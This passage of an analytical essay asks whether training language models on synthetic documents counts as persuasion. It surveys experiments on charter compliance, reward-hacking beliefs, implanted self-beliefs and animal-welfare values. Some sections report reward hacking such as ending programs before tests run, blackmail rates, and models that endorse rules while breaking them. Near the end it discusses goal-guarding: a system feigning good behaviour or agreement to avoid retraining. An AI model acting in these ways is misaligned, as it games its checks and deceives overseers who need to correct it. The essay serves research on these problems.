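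It is also hard to assign a likelihood ratio to a moral argument, because it isn't clear what we would expect to observe if buying eggs were wrong but not if it were fine.

Grading answers about values may require favoring one side of a moral disagreement. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) score models on 26 questions about animal welfare. One criterion is whether an answer avoids suggesting that some animals deserve less care because of their species. A philosopher who argued that chimpanzees deserve more care than shrimps could lose that mark however good her argument was. The grader is a language model, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh haven't yet checked whether human experts agree with it.

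A rough version of the test is still possible for values. A researcher could fill the weaker corpus with arguments that raters of very different moral views all reject, such as one that uses the number of letters in an engineer's surname to decide whether to blackmail him. A pass would show that the model learns less from nonsense than from a serious argument, but not that it can tell a good moral argument from a mediocre one.

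### Saying and doing

A man can be convinced that he ought to stop smoking and still light another cigarette. We might say that the argument persuaded him but his willpower failed. A model's actions can likewise differ greatly from its opinions, so a developer who cares about what the model does needs to measure the two separately.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models to assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. They first trained one model on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter with fixed rules for sharing out the work, such as favouring qualified crews that have had fewer jobs that year. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. In test cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

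They then repeated the fine-tuning, but in 164 of the examples (2 per cent) the assistant saved money by going against the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, but endorsed it in conversation about as often as the first model did. In a related experiment, a model that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheaper crew anyway.

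The assistant's replies made up only about 2 per cent of each example, which left little room for an argument. So a few examples without reasons changed the model's behaviour but hardly affected what it said. If B measured only endorsement, a researcher might find that good arguments for the charter worked better than bad ones without learning which crew the model would choose. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition in one simple setting, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

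Even thorough questioning may not reveal the gap. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by ending a program before the tests run. The trained model expressed this view on tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, including a debate, and judged its own hacks more favourably than the original model did.

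Models that learn to reward hack can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Jose and Stastny could prevent this by telling a model, as it learned to hack, that hacking was acceptable. They hoped that training on the documents beforehand would have the same effect. Instead, models trained on the documents were more misaligned after learning to hack, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55, against 0.25 to 0.36 for models given neither the documents nor the instruction. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the association between hacking and misbehaviour that they had hoped to break. Documents that linked hacking to new ethical stances worked better, and models trained on them adopted those stances after learning to hack.

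A third result comes from *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026), which trained models on synthetic documents conveying facts with moral implications about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training changed the sentiment of the models' answers to direct questions about those subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on practical tasks. Training on liberal or conservative conversations had a wider effect, which was weaker on questions further from the training topics but still appeared in a task that measured gender bias.

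The researchers conclude that training on stated preferences carries over to behaviour more readily than training on beliefs presented as facts. The two kinds of training differed in subject as well as format, so either could explain the difference. Still, the result isn't surprising, because facts affect what we choose to do only in combination with something we already value. Someone can learn how many hens share a cage and not care. The documents may have supplied the facts without the value.

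### Reactions that contain no argument

People also pick up attitudes from how others react, without hearing any argument. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested whether this happens in ten language models. Each training set contained about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written from the point of view of someone with a particular belief about himself. The six beliefs tested were that he is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposites of these. The reactions almost never stated the belief.

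The researchers then gave the models kinds of questions the training hadn't covered, such as why an event had happened. Every model chose replies expressing the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. The models' behaviour also changed. Those trained on reactions that reflected a belief in being incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained on the opposite belief, counting only factual questions that both could answer correctly.

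The size of the effect depended on how the training presented the reactions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22 points when the reactions were the model's own replies in a conversation. It was 16.5 points when the same sentences were presented as the thoughts of someone called Sam, about 14 as entries in the model's own thought record, and about 11 as examples on a therapy worksheet. Because the first-person record had less effect than Sam's thoughts, the researchers think producing the reactions as replies mattered, rather than the use of "I".

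These are beliefs about the self, not moral principles, though "I am worthless" is at least partly a judgement of value. The reactions contain no argument to make worse, so a D* that matched them in every other way would be the same corpus. The update therefore can't meet the condition, and by this test it isn't persuasion. This seems right, since we wouldn't say that a father who panics at every unpaid bill has persuaded his daughter that disaster is always close, even if she grows up believing it.

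The result also creates a problem for tests that do use arguments. An essay on honesty conveys its author's feelings about honesty as well as her reasons, and the feelings might cause most of the change in the model. If the well-argued essays were also warmer than the badly argued ones, the update could pass the test because of the warmth. So D and D* should match in the attitudes they express, as well as in length and repetition.

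### Training on reasons or on behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on examples of good behaviour reduced misconduct such as blackmail much more when the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values. They got a similar benefit from conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice cut the misconduct rate to about 1 per cent. It took about 85 million tokens to match that result with examples in which the assistant faced the dilemma itself.

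One step in making these conversations comes close to varying argument quality. Claude reviewed each conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the assistant's response to fit it better. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent. The quality of the response therefore made a large difference, but "quality" here meant agreement with the constitution, and a rewrite could change the advice as well as the reasons for it. Testing sensitivity to argument quality would require responses that give the same advice with worse reasons.

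Moral arguments don't seem necessary to shift a model's values, at least temporarily. Brazilek and Tidmarsh avoided explicit ethical arguments in their documents and instead associated concern for animals with efficiency, innovation and respected institutions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 77 per cent on their questions after training on the documents, against 40 per cent after training on compassionate answers to users' questions. The documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text, so the comparison doesn't show that documents are a better format. After further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the two models scored almost the same.

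Brazilek and Tidmarsh also report that appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective, whereas credentials made no difference for the factual claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted. Perhaps authority matters more for values, but Brazilek and Tidmarsh's work was exploratory and used a much smaller model.

These documents do offer a reason to be kind to animals, which is that kindness benefits the person who shows it. But a farmer who treats his hens well only because they lay more eggs doesn't care about the hens, and he may stop when it no longer benefits him. A model could learn more from good evidence of such benefits than from bad evidence, and so pass the test, without acquiring the value the developer intended.

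Descriptions of a value may also need examples to go with them. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. First training on documents about the whole charter raised one model's compliance with the other two clauses from 19 to 53 per cent. The gain shrank when they replaced documents that showed those two clauses in use with more descriptions. Kutasov and colleagues likewise think that teaching principles and demonstrating behaviour work best together.

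### If a system guards its goals

An AI system with a goal has a reason to resist retraining, because a retrained version might no longer pursue that goal. Researchers call this goal-guarding, and Jose and Stastny mention it as a way increasingly capable models may resist modification. For example, a system might behave well during training so that its developers see no need to change it. Argument might seem to avoid this problem, since a system that resists retraining could still respond to reasons.

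To change a system's values, reasons would have to appeal to something it already cared about. Suppose a system's only goal is to preserve a forest. We might convince it that controlled fires protect the trees, because that is a claim about how to achieve its goal. If we argue that it should give up some of the forest for a hospital, it may understand the whole argument and still not be persuaded. A system that also wanted to have the right goals might welcome the argument, but it would probably be less determined to guard its present goals anyway. A system that was determined to guard them would have a motive to tell us we had convinced it even if we hadn't.

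Such a system might still have less reason to resist training that passed the argument-quality test. In the earlier example, bad arguments produced 50 of the 80 points of belief. A system could reasonably object to those 50 points, because it would have gained them no matter how weak the case was. If bad arguments had no effect, training on a corpus would be more like reading it, and the developer could fairly claim to have given the system reasons.

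Training that passed the test would still differ from an ordinary argument. Someone who hears an argument can ask a question, raise an objection or walk away, but next-token training has no step for any of these. The system would also normally have only the developer's word that the training had passed the test.

### Honesty and consent

The dispute about SDF is partly about whether a model could trust that word. After Wang and colleagues published their method, one critic argued online that implanting falsehoods would set up an adversarial relationship with models and make them more paranoid. The critic also expected the beliefs to be brittle, and compared the models to party members in Soviet Russia who learned *Pravda*'s propaganda and repeated it on the right occasions, perhaps without truly believing it.

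One of the method's developers replied that the models had learned the claims from documents that looked like web pages, not from training to parrot them in conversation, yet they asserted them in conversation too. The models also couldn't identify which of their beliefs were synthetic when the researchers told them about the method and asked for the truth. The later results of Slocum and colleagues mostly support this reply for plausible facts. The comparison with *Pravda* seems more apt for values, since the model that endorsed the charter still hired the cheaper crew.

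The critic had another objection that doesn't depend on how deep the beliefs go. Developers can hardly avoid some lies and spam in pretraining data, but they choose fine-tuning data carefully, which makes it one of the closest things a model has to direct instruction. On this view, fine-tuning carries an implicit promise of truthfulness, and a developer who uses it to implant falsehoods breaks the promise. (The critic noted that AI systems had written most of this passage.)

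The developer's main answer was disclosure. Suppose a virology professor tells her students on the first day that the course includes some false information, to hinder anyone who hopes to build a weapon. Most people wouldn't think she had wronged them, and the students could still trust her about other things. The developer recommended similar disclosure if anyone used SDF on widely deployed models, and was less worried about models used only for research. The critic doubted that this would build trust, because a model that knows its developers sometimes lie in training might start to distrust everything it learns there. A deployed model might also suspect that it was a research model in a test. The developer admitted being unsure about this.

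Disclosure seems more promising for a narrow subject such as virology than for values. Students can set aside one doubtful topic, but a model's values affect how it handles every topic.

The argument-quality test can't settle this dispute because it doesn't measure whether the premises are true. A corpus of excellent arguments based on invented experiments could pass, and the developer would then have persuaded the model by lying to it. This problem is easier to avoid when teaching values, since a good case for honesty needn't rest on invented evidence.

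Passing the test wouldn't make the training legitimate. A prison governor who played sound arguments against theft over the loudspeakers all night might persuade some prisoners, but they would still have every right to complain. A therapist who cures a man's fear of dogs by gradually exposing him to them relies more on conditioning than on argument, which is fine because he asked her to. Retraining can also be justified without either persuasion or consent. If a medical model recommends dangerous doses, its developer should correct it whether or not she can convince it.

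It is much less clear what consent would mean for a model. A developer could ask it before training whether it agreed, but its answer would depend on earlier training that she also controlled. If training on a few hundred reactions to things like late buses can make a model act as though it were incapable, training on a few hundred cheerful reactions to the idea of being retrained might well get it to say yes.
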